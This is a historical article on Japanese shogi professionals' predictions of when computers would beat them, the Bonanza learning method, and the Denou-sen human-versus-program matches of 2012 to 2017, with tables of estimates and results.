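# Shogi professionals' predictions of computer victory and the Denou-sen matches, 2012–2017

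## Shogi, its professionals and its programs before 2012

Shogi is the Japanese relative of chess. Two players, each starting with twenty pieces, take turns on a nine-by-nine board, and whoever traps the enemy king wins. From the 1990s, shogi professionals and officials publicly predicted when, if ever, a computer would beat the best professionals. The Denou-sen, a series of matches between professionals and programs, tested those predictions from 2012 to 2017. It ended when the program Ponanza beat Amahiko Sato, the holder of the Meijin title, by two games to none. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

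### Why shogi was harder than chess

Much of that delay is due to shogi's drop rule. Captured pieces leave the game in chess, but a shogi player keeps them in hand and may, instead of moving a piece on the board, drop one on almost any empty square as their own.

Drops add many legal moves to a shogi position. Hoki uses a figure of 80 moves per position in *ゲーム木探索の最適制御*, a set of slides on his program Bonanza, and *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a range of about 80 to 120. With 80 moves per position, a program must consider 6,400 positions to look two moves ahead and about 41 million to look four moves ahead. Igami (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation*, puts the number of possible positions at roughly 10^71 for shogi and 10^47 for chess. Matsubara, in *プロ棋士対コンピュータ将棋*, puts the number of possible games at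 10^220 for shogi and 10^120 for chess.

The return of captured pieces to the board causes programs the most difficulty in the endgame. Chess gets simpler as pieces are captured, and Deep Blue had a database with the exact result of every position in which five pieces remained. Programmers could not build such tables for shogi, because captured pieces come back into play. Igami adds that the exact position of a piece matters more in shogi than in chess, and a simple count of material is less useful to a program, because four of the eight types of shogi piece move only one square at a time, compared with two of six in chess.

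The delay also had non-technical causes. Matsubara, a computer scientist who began writing shogi programs in 1977, notes that work on them started a quarter of a century after work on chess, partly because Japanese academia looked down on research into games until the late 1990s.

### Ranks, titles and the Association

A shogi professional holds a licence from the Japan Shogi Association and a rank between 4-dan and 9-dan. Apprentices hold lower grades in the Association's training league, the shoreikai. Kimura, who had been a professional for twenty years when he gave the lecture *講演「人工知能について思うこと」*, says that qualifying takes about ten years; it took him twelve. Amateurs also have dan grades, but an amateur grade indicates much less strength than the same professional grade. According to Takizawa (2019), in *世界コンピュータ将棋選手権の歴史（５）*, top professionals customarily started without a bishop against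 top amateurs until shortly before 2005, and the amateurs still won only about a third of the games.

Professionals also play in a league of five classes, from C2 at the bottom through C1, B2 and B1 to Class A, which has about ten members. The winner of Class A challenges the Meijin, who holds the oldest title in the professional game. Igami ranks that title with Ryuo ("dragon king") as one of the two most prestigious. In 2005 there were around 150 active and 35 retired professionals, all men, according to figures from the Association's website in The Japan Times' *shogi pros warned not to play computers* (2005). Around 50 active and retired women professionals belonged to a separate league with its own titles. A program's win over a women's champion therefore didn't show how it would do against a 4-dan, let alone the Meijin.

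The Association is the professionals' governing body. It pays their game fees and disciplines them, sometimes strictly. A Japanese court's *損害賠償請求事件* (2024) concerns a player whom the Association gave three forfeits and a three-month suspension for wearing his mask below his nose. The court rejected his claims. The Association also has to promote the game. Kimura divides a professional's work between tournament play and the teaching and promotion of shogi. Sponsors pay for the tournaments, and in 2018 he still worried that they might withdraw because the strongest player was now a machine. Any proposal for a public game with a program therefore affected both the players' standing and the Association's income.

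### From beginner to amateur champion

Takenobu Takizawa's group started on the first shogi program in November 1974. Ten years later a program of his played a primary-school champion and earned a grade of 5-kyu, several steps short of amateur 1-dan. According to his chronology in Matsubara and Shiratori (2010), *情報処理学会が日本将棋連盟に「コンピュータ将棋」で挑戦状*, the best programs reached 1-dan around 1995 and then gained a grade about every two years. His table puts them at amateur 5-dan in 2003, and his text at about 2005. Matsubara, an amateur 5-dan himself, seldom beat them from about 2005, even though he knew how they worked.

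That year brought the first serious tests in public. In June the program Gekisashi entered the national Amateur Ryuo tournament among 56 contestants and reached the last sixteen. In July it played two professionals who each started without a bishop, losing to Akira Watanabe, who then held the Ryuo title, and beating Kimura. Kimura was annoyed and felt he would win the next time. By his account, the programs of those years already calculated forced mates better than people did, but their opening and middlegame moves were laughably bad, and they had usually lost before their endgame skill could matter.

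Yukio Kato, one of the leading amateurs, beat the top programs four times in a row between 2005 and 2007. On 5 May 2008 he lost to the program Tanase Shogi, and the reigning Amateur Meijin, Toru Shimizugami, lost to Gekisashi. Both games allowed 15 minutes a side and then 30 seconds a move. Kato said he had not noticed his position going wrong until the program dropped a bishop into it. Yasuaki Murayama, a young professional who was commentating, said it would have to be the professionals' turn next.

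Takizawa does not think those two games put the programs ahead of the top amateurs, and the rest of his record supports him. The programs won four of the eight games it lists against leading amateurs in 2008 and 2009. They lost one of the other four on time, because of a bug, in a position they had already won. In April 2010 they won nine out of ten games against strong amateurs.

### What Bonanza changed

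A shogi program searches through possible continuations and scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function. Tsuruoka (2010), who wrote the program Gekisashi, explains in *選手権優勝記* how programmers used to write this function. They might award 100 points for a pawn and 600 for a gold general, add up each side's points and subtract one total from the other. Judging how well a piece is placed relative to the kings and its neighbours takes many more numbers. Programmers adjusted all of these numbers by hand, which Tsuruoka says took up a large share of the work.

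Kunihito Hoki was a chemist at the University of Toronto who knew little about shogi and had read the literature on computer chess rather than on computer shogi. He released his shogi program, Bonanza, as free software in June 2005. In May 2006 it won the world championship for shogi programs at its first attempt.

Hoki took full-width search from chess. Gekisashi searched a few lines deeply, choosing moves by how likely a professional was to play them. Bonanza searched practically every legal move and relied on pruning to reduce the computation. With 80 moves in each position, a plain search *n* moves deep visits 80^*n* positions. Once one reply refutes a move, the program can skip the other replies, which in the ideal case cuts the figure to its square root, about 8.9^*n*. Further shortcuts brought Hoki's ideal figure down to 2.23^*n*. In practice, according to his slides, thinking time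 grew like 3^*n* in the opening and 5^*n* in the endgame. As Takizawa points out, some of these shortcuts can in principle miss a good move, but they worked well enough.

The evaluation function was the bigger departure. Hoki let the computer fit the numbers to the games of strong players, in roughly these steps:

1. Take a position from a game record and treat the move that the player chose as the correct one.
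2. Play out every legal move in that position, follow each with a shallow search, and score the position at the end of the best line.
3. Compare the scores. Each alternative that scores higher than the player's move counts as an error.
4. Shift every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the total error over all the positions.
5. Search again, because the new parameters may have changed the best lines, and repeat until the error stops falling.

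In Hoki's notation the quantity to reduce is

$$J(v)=\sum_{P}\sum_{m\geq 1}T\big(\xi(p_m,v)-\xi(p_0,v)\big)$$

Here *v* is the list of parameters, *P* runs over the positions in the records, *p*₀ is the position after the expert's move, and *p*ₘ is the position after alternative *m*. The function *ξ* is the score from the shallow search, and *T* rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as its argument passes zero. *J* therefore approximates the number of moves that the program scores above the expert's. Hoki also fixed the sum of the piece values, to rule out the useless solution of setting every parameter to zero, and penalised large parameter values to keep the program from fitting noise in the data.

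Takizawa says earlier evaluation functions had about 1,000 items. The version in Hoki's slides had some 10,000 parameters, which he fitted to 30,000 professional games and 30,000 from an online club. Igami describes a later version with 50 million, many of them for the relative positions of three pieces. He finds it almost incredible that Deep Blue's engineers set 8,150 by hand, and nobody could do that with 50 million. But the method could make the program undervalue rooks if a professional gave one up for an attack that succeeded ten moves later, because the search was too shallow to reach the gain.

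Other programmers had already used machine learning in parts of their programs, but according to Igami they agree that Hoki was the first to build an evaluation function with it. Hoki published his source code in January 2009. *Comparison Training for Computer Chinese Chess* (2018) records that most of the top shogi programs then adopted this kind of training. Tsuruoka held out longer than most because he was attached to the function he had built and feared that the program would lose its character. He changed his mind after Gekisashi finished sixth of eight in the 2009 final, with two wins and five losses. By his estimate, the program gained about 400 rating points over the following months, perhaps 300 of them from learning. Until then he had considered 100 points a year excellent. On the usual Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91 per cent.

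### The ban of October 2005

On 18 September 2005, in the town of Komatsu, the 5-dan professional Takanori Hashimoto played the program Tacos without a handicap. JAIST (2005), where researchers had developed Tacos, called it the first public game of its kind. Tacos had the better position until about the 80th move, but then it started to play strange moves, and Hashimoto came back to win.

Within a month the Association told its professionals not to play programs in public without its permission. One of its directors, Kazuyoshi Nishimura, told The Japan Times that a single loss could create the impression that professionals "are weaker than the software". The president, Kunio Yonenaga, gave another reason: "A match with a computer has a market value of its own." Kimura likewise remembers that the Association feared hastily arranged games would eventually lead to a defeat, with press coverage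 that would damage the profession's reputation, and that Yonenaga wanted any such match to be a large, sponsored event. The Association occasionally approved a game. On 23 October 2005 it let Toshiyuki Moriuchi, then Meijin, play the program YSS at a bishop handicap, and he won. In March 2007 a securities firm sponsored the kind of event Yonenaga wanted, a game without a handicap between Watanabe and Bonanza, which Watanabe won.

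### The challenge of 2010

The next game took three years to arrange. The Information Processing Society of Japan, the country's main learned society for computing, would turn fifty in 2010, and Matsubara sat on its board. Over drinks after a board meeting in 2007, he and the vice-president, Hideyuki Nakashima, came up with the idea of having a program beat a top professional for the anniversary. They planned for it to play a woman professional early in 2009, a male professional that autumn and a top player in 2010, ideally Yoshiharu Habu, who was then Meijin. A likely sponsor pulled out, the financial crisis deterred the others, and by late 2009 no game had taken place. Nakashima worried that the programs would soon be too strong for a match to be worth holding. In December he and Yonenaga agreed to go ahead even without a sponsor.

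On 2 April 2010 the Society's officers, in academic gowns, handed Yonenaga a written challenge on Japanese paper. Masuda (2010) printed it together with the reply. The Society declared that, after thirty-five years of hardship, it had completed a program strong enough to equal a Meijin. Yonenaga accepted in the same mock-heroic style, said he was impressed by the Society's nerve and insolent attitude, and named Ichiyo Shimizu, the leading woman player, as the first opponent. Nakashima wrote that the Association was still optimistic and meant to bring out the Meijin only in about five years, whereas he himself wanted to crush Shimizu and play the Meijin sooner.

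The Society's entry was Akara 2010, named after a Buddhist term for 10^224. It combined Gekisashi, GPS Shogi, Bonanza and YSS, all past world champions, and ran on a cluster of more than a hundred computers as well as powerful PCs. Each program proposed a move after about two minutes. If all four agreed, Akara played it. If not, they kept searching and voted again, for up to about eight minutes, after which Akara played the move with the most points. Gekisashi's vote counted for three points and each of the others for two. *清水女流王将 vs あから２０１０* (2011) shows from the logs that the four programs often backed entirely different moves.

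Deep Blue's team had given Kasparov no information about its machine. Matsubara wanted to avoid that complaint, so his side explained Akara to Shimizu and gave her the four programs to practise against, though on much slower hardware than she would face in the match. They played at the University of Tokyo on 11 October 2010, with three hours each and then a minute a move. Akara's human team had picked an opening that tends to lead to a sharp fight, because programs handled slow manoeuvring less well. In the middlegame Akara played a move that looked like a mistake but wasn't. Shimizu spent a long time on it, ran short of time for the ending, made a mistake and lost in 86 moves. Professionals thought she had been level or better until late in the game, while Akara's own evaluations had favoured Akara from the opening onwards. Matsubara had been telling reporters that Akara had a 95 per cent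 chance of winning, but privately he put it at 75 per cent.

This was the first win by a program over any professional in a public game without a handicap, and the professionals had little other evidence of how strong the programs were. Takizawa's tables for 2006 to 2010 contain 35 games between programs and strong amateurs and two with professionals, Watanabe's and Shimizu's. The programs were improving so fast that Watanabe's game was out of date by 2010. The amateurs had never had more than an hour on the clock, far less than professionals get in important games. Ratings did not show how the programs compared with humans either, because the programs earned them mostly by playing one another. Tsuruoka put Gekisashi at close to 3,000 on Floodgate, a server for such games, but admitted that he did not clearly know what human strength that corresponded to.

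*編集にあたって* (Ito, 2010) warns, based on the earlier matches in checkers and Othello, that it matters a great deal whom a program plays and when. The Association decided both under the ban, and few of its members felt any need to press for more games. Kimura says that professionals of his generation thought about their tournament results and hardly about software. Takizawa believes the programs had reached the level of an average professional by 2010 but not that of the best, and he wishes there had been many games with top professionals in those years.

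## What professionals and officials predicted, 1996–2017

When Yoshiharu Habu was asked in 1996 when a computer would beat him, his one-word answer was "2015". Takizawa and Grimbergen (2000) reported it in *Computer Shogi through 2000*, and Takizawa returned to it in *Computer Shogi 2000 through 2004*, after the 2004 championship for programs. Takizawa does not say who asked the question or what reasons Habu gave. He calls Habu the best human player, so Habu was in effect predicting when computers would overtake humans at shogi.

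The results of the time gave little support for so early a date. Matsubara (2015) recalls in *人工知能は世の中をどう変えるか*, a set of lecture slides, that Garry Kasparov was still beating Deep Blue at chess in 1996, with three wins, two draws and a loss. Shogi programs were much weaker. In 1995 Hiroyuki Iida, a shogi professional and associate professor at Shizuoka University, had rated the best of them at a strong amateur 1-dan, about the level of a good club player. Habu was therefore allowing them about twenty years to get from club level to the top of the profession. Earlier forecasters had been far more cautious. When Takizawa's group wrote the first shogi program in 1974, programs were expected to need about fifty years to reach amateur 1-dan, but they took about twenty-one.

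Predictions about computer chess had already been wrong in both directions. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that a program would beat the world champion within ten years, which Matsubara calls a tall story. In the 1960s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus said programs never would. Deep Blue's win in 1997 came about thirty years after Simon's date and proved Dreyfus wrong. In September 1998 the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan published *Computer Shogi Will Come of Age* (1998), an article on the same question for shogi. Its Japanese title translates as "Can a computer beat the shogi Meijin? 'Computer vs. human Meijin' as seen by professionals".

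### The view from the handicap games

Habu's colleagues seem to have taken the programs less seriously than he did. After the 2004 championship, Takizawa wrote that Habu was one of the few professionals who recognised how much the programs had improved. As a programmer, Takizawa had an interest in saying so, but a game played at that championship supports his claim.

Kiyokazu Katsumata, a 5-dan professional who had followed the championships for ten years, played the winning program each year at a handicap. In 2003 he started without his rook and bishop, the two strongest pieces, and lost to IS Shogi. In 2004 he gave up only the rook and lost to YSS. According to Takizawa, almost nobody had imagined that a program could win on those terms, since student champions had won only about a third of their games against professional champions at the same handicap. After that year's championship Katsumata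 estimated the top programs at about amateur 5-dan. In 2005 he gave up only the bishop, a smaller handicap than the rook, and lost to Gekisashi. These were quick games, with 25 minutes a side, and handicap results are weak evidence of how a program would do on level terms.

Takizawa forecast that a good program would beat a professional "in the near future". He thought Habu's prediction of 2015 was reasonable but demanding, because Habu would be only 45 and still at his peak. He suspected that beating Habu might take special-purpose hardware like the chips in Deep Blue. Feng-hsiung Hsu, of the Deep Blue team, had shown an interest in designing a shogi chip, but nobody had taken concrete steps to build one. Takizawa also left open whether existing methods would reach a limit. The big gain later came from a new method, Bonanza's machine learning, on ordinary computers.

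### Watanabe against Bonanza

Of the professionals covered here, Akira Watanabe's opinion is the easiest to follow over time, because he kept commenting on the programs after playing one. On 21 March 2007, as holder of the Ryuo title, he played the program Bonanza without a handicap in a game sponsored by Daiwa Securities. Each side had two hours, then one minute per move, and Bonanza ran on a single computer with eight processor cores.

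Watanabe rated Bonanza between 1-dan and 3-dan. If he meant the grades of the apprentices' league, that was one to three steps below the lowest professional rank. He prepared by studying Bonanza's old games, so he expected a weaker opponent than the version he faced, which had improved software and a faster machine. Bonanza moved first and played an opening he had foreseen, with its king enclosed in a corner behind its other pieces. Some of its later moves looked poor to him, but he spent time on them in case he had missed something.

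He won after 112 moves. Afterwards he said he could have lost if Bonanza had defended before going into the endgame, where it was strongest, instead of attacking at once. On his blog he admitted he had thought that programs "still had quite a way to go", and said people now had to recognise that the programs were becoming a match for professionals.

Habu was less impressed, and in the evening edition of the *Nihon Keizai Shimbun* on 26 March he rated Bonanza's play at 2-dan in the apprentices' league, two grades short of a professional. The next championship for programs, in May, gave some support to his lower estimate. Bonanza came fourth, and the winner, YSS, then lost a 15-minute game to the amateur Yukio Kato. Even Hoki, who wrote Bonanza, put shogi programs only a little above amateur 5-dan in 2008.

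### Ten more years

On 27 June 2008 Watanabe reportedly told the *Yomiuri Shimbun* that he thought he could keep beating shogi software for the next ten years, a forecast that ran to mid-2018. Less than two months earlier, programs had beaten two of Japan's leading amateurs.

This is compatible with what Watanabe had written after the Bonanza game, although it sounds like a retreat. In 2007 he was writing about professionals in general, and in 2008 about himself, one of the strongest of them. Ten years was also a reasonable estimate given how fast the programs were then improving. He could hardly have allowed for the machine learning that gave Gekisashi roughly three good years' progress in a matter of months, because it spread only after Hoki published Bonanza's source code, seven months after the interview.

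A month after Shimizu lost to Akara in October 2010, Watanabe told *The Daily Yomiuri* that Shimizu had had plenty of chances to win. He was still judging the program by its opponent's mistakes. By September 2012, he was telling the *Asahi Shimbun* that programs played at the level of a 4-dan professional and that the computer sometimes found moves for him.

4-dan is the lowest professional rank, so this estimate still placed the programs some way below the title holders. The estimate is imprecise, though, because rank reflects a player's whole career rather than current form. In 2013 Yasuaki Tsukada, a 9-dan aged 48, was in the same league class as Kohei Funae, a 5-dan aged 26. A program of "4-dan strength" might therefore have been a fair opponent for many players ranked well above 4-dan.

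At least one member of Class A still underestimated the programs after that. Before his Denou-sen game in April 2013, Hiroyuki Miura promised to play with all his heart and soul, and he did prepare. After losing, he said he would have started preparing earlier and with more urgency had he known how strong GPS Shogi was.

### What the Association expected

Kunio Yonenaga, the Association's president, sounded more confident in public than his decisions suggest he was. In 2005 he banned professionals from playing programs in public unless the organisers paid at least ¥100 million a game. *Shōgi showdown for supercomputer* (Otake, 2011) attributes the ban to a realisation that defeat by a computer was imminent. Yonenaga explained his thinking in the January 2011 issue of the monthly *Chuo Koron*, saying that a professional's win over a computer was "no news", while a loss became a big deal.

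The first half of that is doubtful. According to Hoki's slides, Watanabe's win over Bonanza was reported in colour on a newspaper's front page and on the national television news, and NHK's satellite channel made an hour-long documentary about it. The second half suggests that Yonenaga, as president, was not sure his members would go on winning, since he would otherwise have had much less reason to ration the games.

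In the summer of 2010, a few months before Shimizu's game, Yonenaga wrote an article for the Information Processing Society's magazine. Takeshi Ito, a cognitive scientist who edited the feature and was working on the computer's side, describes the article in his introduction as acknowledging the programs' strength while showing a determination not to lose to them yet. Read as a forecast, this leaves open a later computer victory without giving a date, whereas Dreyfus had said "never".

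In 2010 Nakashima, who was on the opposing side, reported that the Association planned to have the Meijin play in about five years. This is the closest the Association came to giving a date, and it would have meant a match around 2015, the year Habu had named. However, the Association had commercial reasons to build up to such a match slowly, regardless of how strong it thought the programs were.

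Yonenaga chose himself for the next game. He was 68 and had retired from play eight years earlier, though Otake still counted him among the biggest names in shogi. His choice meant that the active male professionals did not play the programs for another year.

### What the programmers expected

The programmers were generally more optimistic about their programs, sometimes too optimistic. Matsubara says that in 2007 researchers thought a program could beat a top professional by 2010, and the Society planned its anniversary project on that basis. The Society's 2010 boast that its program could equal a Meijin is hard to take as a serious estimate. TechWave (2010), a technology news site, remarked that the announcement could pass for an April Fool's joke a day late. Matsubara's public forecast for the Shimizu game later that year was also well above his private one.

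Eiki Ito, who wrote the program Bonkras, was more careful when Otake interviewed him in the autumn of 2011, before Bonkras played Yonenaga. He rated the top programs level with lower- to middle-ranking professionals. He declined to predict the result because it depended on how far Yonenaga could get back into training by January. He said computers would eventually beat the greatest players, but he didn't name a year. Ito, who was 49, planned to move on to go after that and then to mahjong, though he joked that he might be too old by then. He didn't expect shogi to suffer, because people still watch athletes run even though they know cars are faster.

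Ito's estimate is slightly higher than the one Watanabe gave ten months later, but not by much. The same is true of most of the estimates of current strength:

| Date | Who | Level given to the programs | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Hiroyuki Iida, professional and computer scientist | Strong amateur 1-dan | Takizawa |
| 2004 | Kiyokazu Katsumata, 5-dan professional | About amateur 5-dan | Takizawa |
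| March 2007 | Yoshiharu Habu | 2-dan apprentice (Bonanza) | *Nihon Keizai Shimbun* |
| 2008 | Kunihito Hoki, programmer | A little above amateur 5-dan | Hoki |
| November 2011 | Eiki Ito, programmer | Lower- to middle-ranking professional | Otake |
| September 2012 | Akira Watanabe | 4-dan professional | *Asahi Shimbun* |
| May 2015 | Hitoshi Matsubara, researcher | Would outscore Habu at full strength | Matsubara |

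Professionals and programmers who had looked closely at the programs gave them similar grades, but they had much less evidence of how fast the programs would improve.

By the time of his lecture on 31 May 2015, Matsubara thought the programs had overtaken the best player. He said that computers at full strength would already win more games than they lost against Habu, and that in five or six years no human would be able to win at all. In Othello, the human champion had played a program too late, in 1997, and had lost badly. Matsubara expected the same result in shogi if a proper match took place four or five years after his lecture. He also thought that the top players might never face a program, and that people would simply find one day that computers were ahead.

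One objection to forecasts like his was that a program trained on human games could not become better than humans. The objection has some force against Hoki's method, which relies on professionals' moves. But one player's mistakes have little effect among tens of thousands of games, and the program searches much deeper in play than it did in training. Matsubara answered that GPS Shogi had beaten Miura with a new move, and that the Meijin had copied a new move from Ponanza in the fifth game of the 2013 Meijin match.

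Matsubara said that researchers were replacing human games with games between programs, because there was less and less to learn from weaker players. He gave the example of positions in which a king escapes into the enemy camp. These seldom arise in professional games, so a program trained only on those games would have few examples to learn from, but programmers could have programs play each other from such positions as often as they liked.

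## The matches and their conditions, 2012–2017

The Denou-sen consisted of 20 games over six years. Programs won 14, professionals won five, and one was a draw. Takizawa (2020) lists every game in *世界コンピュータ将棋選手権の歴史（６）*. Neither side gave a handicap, and a player who ran out of main time had a minute for each further move.

| Date | Professional | Program | Main time each | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
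| 14 Jan 2012 | Kunio Yonenaga, retired | Bonkras | 3 hours | Program |
| 23 Mar 2013 | Koru Abe, 4-dan | Shueso | 4 hours | Professional |
| 30 Mar 2013 | Shinichi Sato, 4-dan | Ponanza | 4 hours | Program |
| 6 Apr 2013 | Kohei Funae, 5-dan | Tsutsukana | 4 hours | Program |
| 13 Apr 2013 | Yasuaki Tsukada, 9-dan | Puella α | 4 hours | Draw |
| 20 Apr 2013 | Hiroyuki Miura, 8-dan | GPS Shogi | 4 hours | Program |
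| 15 Mar 2014 | Tatsuya Sugai, 5-dan | Shueso | 5 hours | Program |
| 22 Mar 2014 | Shinya Sato, 6-dan | YaneuraOu | 5 hours | Program |
| 29 Mar 2014 | Masayuki Toyoshima, 7-dan | YSS | 5 hours | Professional |
| 5 Apr 2014 | Taku Morishita, 9-dan | Tsutsukana | 5 hours | Program |
| 12 Apr 2014 | Nobuyuki Yashiki, 9-dan | Ponanza | 5 hours | Program |
| 14 Mar 2015 | Shintaro Saito, 5-dan | Apery | 5 hours | Professional |
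| 21 Mar 2015 | Takuya Nagase, 6-dan | Selene | 5 hours | Professional |
| 28 Mar 2015 | Akira Inaba, 7-dan | YaneuraOu | 5 hours | Program |
| 4 Apr 2015 | Yasuaki Murayama, 7-dan | Ponanza | 5 hours | Program |
| 11 Apr 2015 | Chikara Akutsu, 8-dan | AWAKE | 5 hours | Professional |
| 9–10 Apr 2016 | Takayuki Yamasaki, Eio | Ponanza | 8 hours | Program |
| 21–22 May 2016 | Takayuki Yamasaki, Eio | Ponanza | 8 hours | Program |
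| 1 Apr 2017 | Amahiko Sato, Meijin and Eio | Ponanza | 5 hours | Program |
| 20 May 2017 | Amahiko Sato, Meijin and Eio | Ponanza | 5 hours | Program |

### Yonenaga against Bonkras

Yonenaga watched Bonkras win the computer shogi championship in May 2011 and offered to play the program without a handicap. The internet company Dwango, the publisher Chuo Koron Shinsha and the Association organised the game. Bonkras ran on six servers and searched about 18 million positions a second.

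Eiki Ito gave Yonenaga a computer with Bonkras installed to help him prepare. Yonenaga already knew that he would move second, and Hoki told him that programs derived from Bonanza behaved oddly if he replied to the first move by moving his king. He played many practice games, including a public one on 21 December 2011, in which he tried the king move and lost in 85 moves. He made the same move in the match. Kimura thinks he wanted to get away from the recorded games such programs had trained on, and then to hem Bonkras in with his gold and silver generals. Some programs of the time repeated moves when they could not find a way through. The plan seemed to be working until Bonkras broke out and won in 113 moves.

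Asiajin (2012), a site covering Japanese technology, called Yonenaga's loss the first time a computer had beaten a top professional. According to Kimura, most professionals learned little from the match because Yonenaga had been retired for years and had chosen a strange opening. The amount of work struck Kimura, since Yonenaga had put in about as much time as an active player would have and had still lost. Kimura already had tournament opponents to study and didn't want to take on a program as well.

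### 2013: no limit on hardware

Right after his defeat, Yonenaga announced that five active professionals would play the five best programs from the next championship, but he died before the match took place. The Association chose the players from volunteers and nominees rather than just taking the five strongest professionals. Dwango broadcast the match. According to a chapter in *将棋と文学スタディーズ*, a collection on shogi and literature, Dwango's chairman, Nobuo Kawakami, named shogi, anime and politics as the three main kinds of content on its video service, Niconico.

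The programmers could use any hardware they could get. Tsutsukana ran on a single processor and Ponanza on ten. According to a September 2013 article in the Information Processing Society's magazine, GPS Shogi used about 700 machines, most of them iMacs. It searched some 280 million positions a second.

Koru Abe, 18, won the first game easily with a plan aimed at a gap in Shueso's play. A week later Shinichi Sato became the first active professional to lose a public game to a program. He had the better position until the middle of the game, then began to make mistakes, according to The Japan Times' *Computer beats active shogi pro for first time* (2013). Funae also lost from a good position, after Tsutsukana prolonged the game with a series of awkward moves. Time pressure probably contributed to both defeats, since each man used all but a minute of his four hours.

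The fourth game ended in a draw after 230 moves, although Puella α had held a winning position. Tsukada moved his king into the enemy camp, where it is very hard to trap. If both kings get that far, the players can count pieces instead of playing for checkmate, with five points for a rook or bishop and one for any other piece except the king. A player with at least 24 points does not lose. Puella α did not account for these points properly, and Tsukada captured one piece after another until he had enough for a draw.

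The last game was the most important because Miura ranked second in Class A. He relied on established opening theory rather than a trick, and both sides built the same strong castle around their kings. GPS Shogi attacked first and turned a small advantage into a win in 102 moves. Miura regretted his preparation and said he had not yet worked out where he went wrong. This worried the professionals more than Sato's defeat, which they could explain by his mistakes.

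The programs won the match 3–1, with one draw. Noboru Kosaku (古作), in *将棋AIの進化が公式戦の戦型選択に与えた影響*, calls the match a turning point and attributes the result partly to the extra hardware. Kimura thought at the time that the programs were about as strong as the professionals.

### 2014: one computer and no changes

For 2014 the organisers reduced the hardware allowed, limiting each program to a single six-core processor. A preliminary tournament in November 2013 selected the five programs, and their developers could not change them afterwards. The professionals could practise against the programs for the four months before the match. Each side also had an hour more thinking time than in 2013.

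The new rules cut Ponanza's speed from about 30 million positions a second to about 3 million. Ponanza still beat Yashiki, another Class A player, and the programs won the match 4–1. Masayuki Toyoshima was the only professional to win, beating YSS in 83 moves and using little more than two of his five hours. The 2013 result had therefore not depended on clusters of machines, and practice alone was not enough for the other four professionals to win.

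Two rematches outside the 20 games give mixed evidence on whether the conditions affected the results. On 31 December 2013, Funae beat the same version of Tsutsukana that had beaten him in April, this time running on one six-core processor. In July 2014, Sugai played Shueso again with eight hours each and lost a game that lasted almost 20 hours, including breaks.

Both Watanabe and Habu were impressed by the programs' play in 2014. Watanabe wrote on his blog that a human could not have thought of some of Ponanza's moves. He wasn't sure they were the best moves, but added, "I feel like I'm watching something incredible." Habu told the *Asahi Shimbun* that the machines had seemed "extraordinarily strong". In an interview that September, which Yano quotes in a student thesis at Kochi University of Technology, Habu also said that winning and losing did not mean very much. In his view, a computer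 responds to the current position, while two human players each start with a broad idea of the game they want, and this gives their manoeuvring its meaning.

Some people who worked on programs rated them even higher. Iida, the professional turned computer scientist, said in a 2014 lecture that programs could now give professionals a rook handicap and win. Kimura, who was in the audience, wondered what Iida was talking about.

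### 2015: two wins through program faults

The professionals won only the 2015 match, 3–2, under much the same rules as in 2014. Lecture slides published by the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (人工知能学会) label two of the programs' three losses as due to a foul and a bug. The first game, in which Saito beat Apery, has no such label.

Selene committed the foul in the second game. A shogi piece that moves into, within or out of the far third of the board can usually promote, but the player may decline. A promoted bishop keeps all its old moves and gains new ones, so players hardly ever have a reason to decline. The few exceptions mostly involve the rule against checkmating by dropping a pawn, because a weaker bishop can leave the enemy king an escape and make the pawn drop legal. A programmer may therefore leave out moves in which a bishop declines promotion.

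Nagase captured a pawn with his bishop, gave check and declined to promote. Selene could not recognise such a move. According to *ルール通りに動くゲームAIの作成*, a teaching example from Kindai University (近畿大学情報論理工学研究室), Selene then dropped a silver general elsewhere on the board and left its own king in check, which is illegal and loses the game at once.

Inaba and Murayama then lost to YaneuraOu and Ponanza, so the fifth game decided the match. Akutsu had found a fault in AWAKE while studying it beforehand. He played to trigger it and won. Excluding the Selene and AWAKE games, the professionals had one win and two losses.

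These wins led to an argument about whether the match had measured playing strength at all. According to the slides from 人工知能学会, the professionals' 2015 victory was only nominal, and the match was in effect a handicap match in their favor, because each program ran on one fixed computer and its author could not change it for months while a professional studied it. Unlike a human, who can avoid a trick after falling for it once, a frozen program will repeat the same mistake even if its author already knows about the fault.

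Yano objects to the professionals' tactics rather than the rules. He accepts that players should prepare for a particular opponent, but thinks trick moves are different and that Nagase was avoiding a real contest. Nagase had said he wanted to skip the middlegame, where programs were strongest. Yano suspects the professionals were intimidated, and he tried to reproduce the effect with a simplified poker game. He told one group that their opponent was a computer and would be hard to outwit, while a second group played one another. Players who faced a bet while holding a weak card called 43 per cent of the time against the computer and 71.5 per cent against people. The theoretical optimum was 75 per cent.

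The experiment is weak evidence for his view of the match, because only ten people faced the computer in that role and two of them almost never called. Nagase's own explanation also doesn't depend on fear. If a program is strongest in the middlegame, a player who wants to win has good reason to keep the middlegame short.

The professionals also had a good case under the rules, since Nagase's move was legal and a shogi program should recognize every legal move. The restrictions on hardware and updates can't explain the result by themselves, because the programs had won 4–1 under similar restrictions a year earlier. But both wins depended on faults that a programmer could repair once he knew about them. They show that a well-prepared professional could find faults in these versions of Selene and AWAKE, but they are little evidence of how either program would have done in a long series after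 repairs. Ponanza, meanwhile, had now won in three successive years.

That November, Matsubara announced in the Information Processing Society's magazine that the society was ending its own project to beat a top professional. He considered the project's aim achieved in practice, although no top professional had played a program since it began. He used "top professional" to mean someone who had held several titles, such as Meijin or Ryuo, over a period of years.

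### Ponanza against the Eio

From 2016 the professionals held a tournament to choose their representative. The winner took the title of Eio and played two games against the winner of a tournament for programs, with each side moving first in one game. The first Eio, Takayuki Yamasaki, played Ponanza.

Yamasaki's two games against Ponanza were the longest of the series. The organisers' rules, published on the 電王戦 website, gave each side eight hours spread over two days. At the end of the first day, Yamasaki wrote down his next move and sealed it. Ponanza's operator then had to stop the program until the morning, so only Yamasaki could think about the position overnight. Ponanza could keep calculating during meal breaks. It had to use the same standard hardware as in its qualifying tournament, and its programmer could improve the software only for a limited period afterwards. He could also resign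 on its behalf. A robot arm moved the pieces. Yamasaki lost both games.

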